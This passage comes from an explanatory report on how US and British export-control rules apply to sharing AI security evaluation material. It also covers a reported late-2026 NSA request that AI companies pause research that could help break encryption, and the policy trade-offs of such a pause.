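The Bureau of Industry and Security lists four questions for deciding whether training qualifies as disclosure or incident response: who will receive the information, why they need it, what exactly the sender will give them, and what they will do with it. These questions work nearly as well for evaluations. An engineer who can't say what the recipient will do with the file probably isn't ready to send it.

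The plan should cover the laboratory's own foreign staff as well as visitors, or it could miss most of the deemed exports.

A written ruling from BIS is most useful for the harness, because its classification is the least certain. The laboratory should describe later changes accurately, because a ruling on a general coding harness may not cover a version with an added exploit library.

An individual licence makes more sense when the laboratory already knows that no exception fits, for example because a Saudi government institute wants the controlled transcripts. BIS expects applicants to list and describe each item separately, including any encryption software that comes with the cyber tools. It may return an incomplete application or hold it without action. The laboratory could save time by applying for the whole exchange before the evaluation starts, not when it has an urgent exploit to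 send.

British institutes and contractors face a similar choice. A licence covering several transfers to named partners would suit a recurring joint exercise better than a new application for each batch of transcripts.

### The NSA's request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the US government reportedly restricted some AI security research without using export law. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

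Accounts of the response differ. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies stopped. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who say all three did. According to the report, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google had almost stopped its work in November. Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters, and OpenAI referred Reuters to a joint statement.

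In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that while testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They promptly told the US government. They say the weaknesses don't affect the new American standards for resisting quantum computers and aren't an immediate threat to the public.

The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were strengthening safeguards so that their models wouldn't help people attack widely used cryptography. They didn't announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

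This doesn't contradict the reports of a pause, because a company can comply with a request it thinks is only partly wise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more supportive in a podcast the next day. He said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

Export law would have been a poor tool for stopping the research. It can restrict sending a code-breaking method to London or showing it to a French colleague in San Francisco, but it generally doesn't stop American researchers in the same office from developing the method further. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and a licence requirement wouldn't do much to prevent that either.

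A request can cover domestic research and take effect without a long argument about control list entries. But its terms aren't public, so nobody outside the discussions can tell whether it allows warning a vendor or sharing results with an ally. A company that disagrees has no published decision to challenge. That may be tolerable for a few weeks while officials deal with an urgent discovery, but it is a bad way to run a permanent system.

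By keeping their methods private, the companies also make it harder to rely on export law's exclusions for published information and fundamental research. If Anthropic wanted to send AISI an unpublished method for recovering secret keys, it would have to consider the encryption controls, which still apply to exports to Britain.

The NSA is considering more lasting rules, according to The Jerusalem Post. The rules might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, how the government would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

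Clearances would affect foreign staff much more than ACE does. They normally go only to US citizens, so a British researcher in San Francisco could be barred from cryptography work even though she can read controlled transcripts about browser exploits without a licence. Foreign institutes would also find it harder to check a laboratory's claims, because the laboratory might not be allowed to tell anyone there.

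A purely voluntary pause has a different weakness. It binds only the companies that agree to it, and as Anthropic and OpenAI point out in their statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research.
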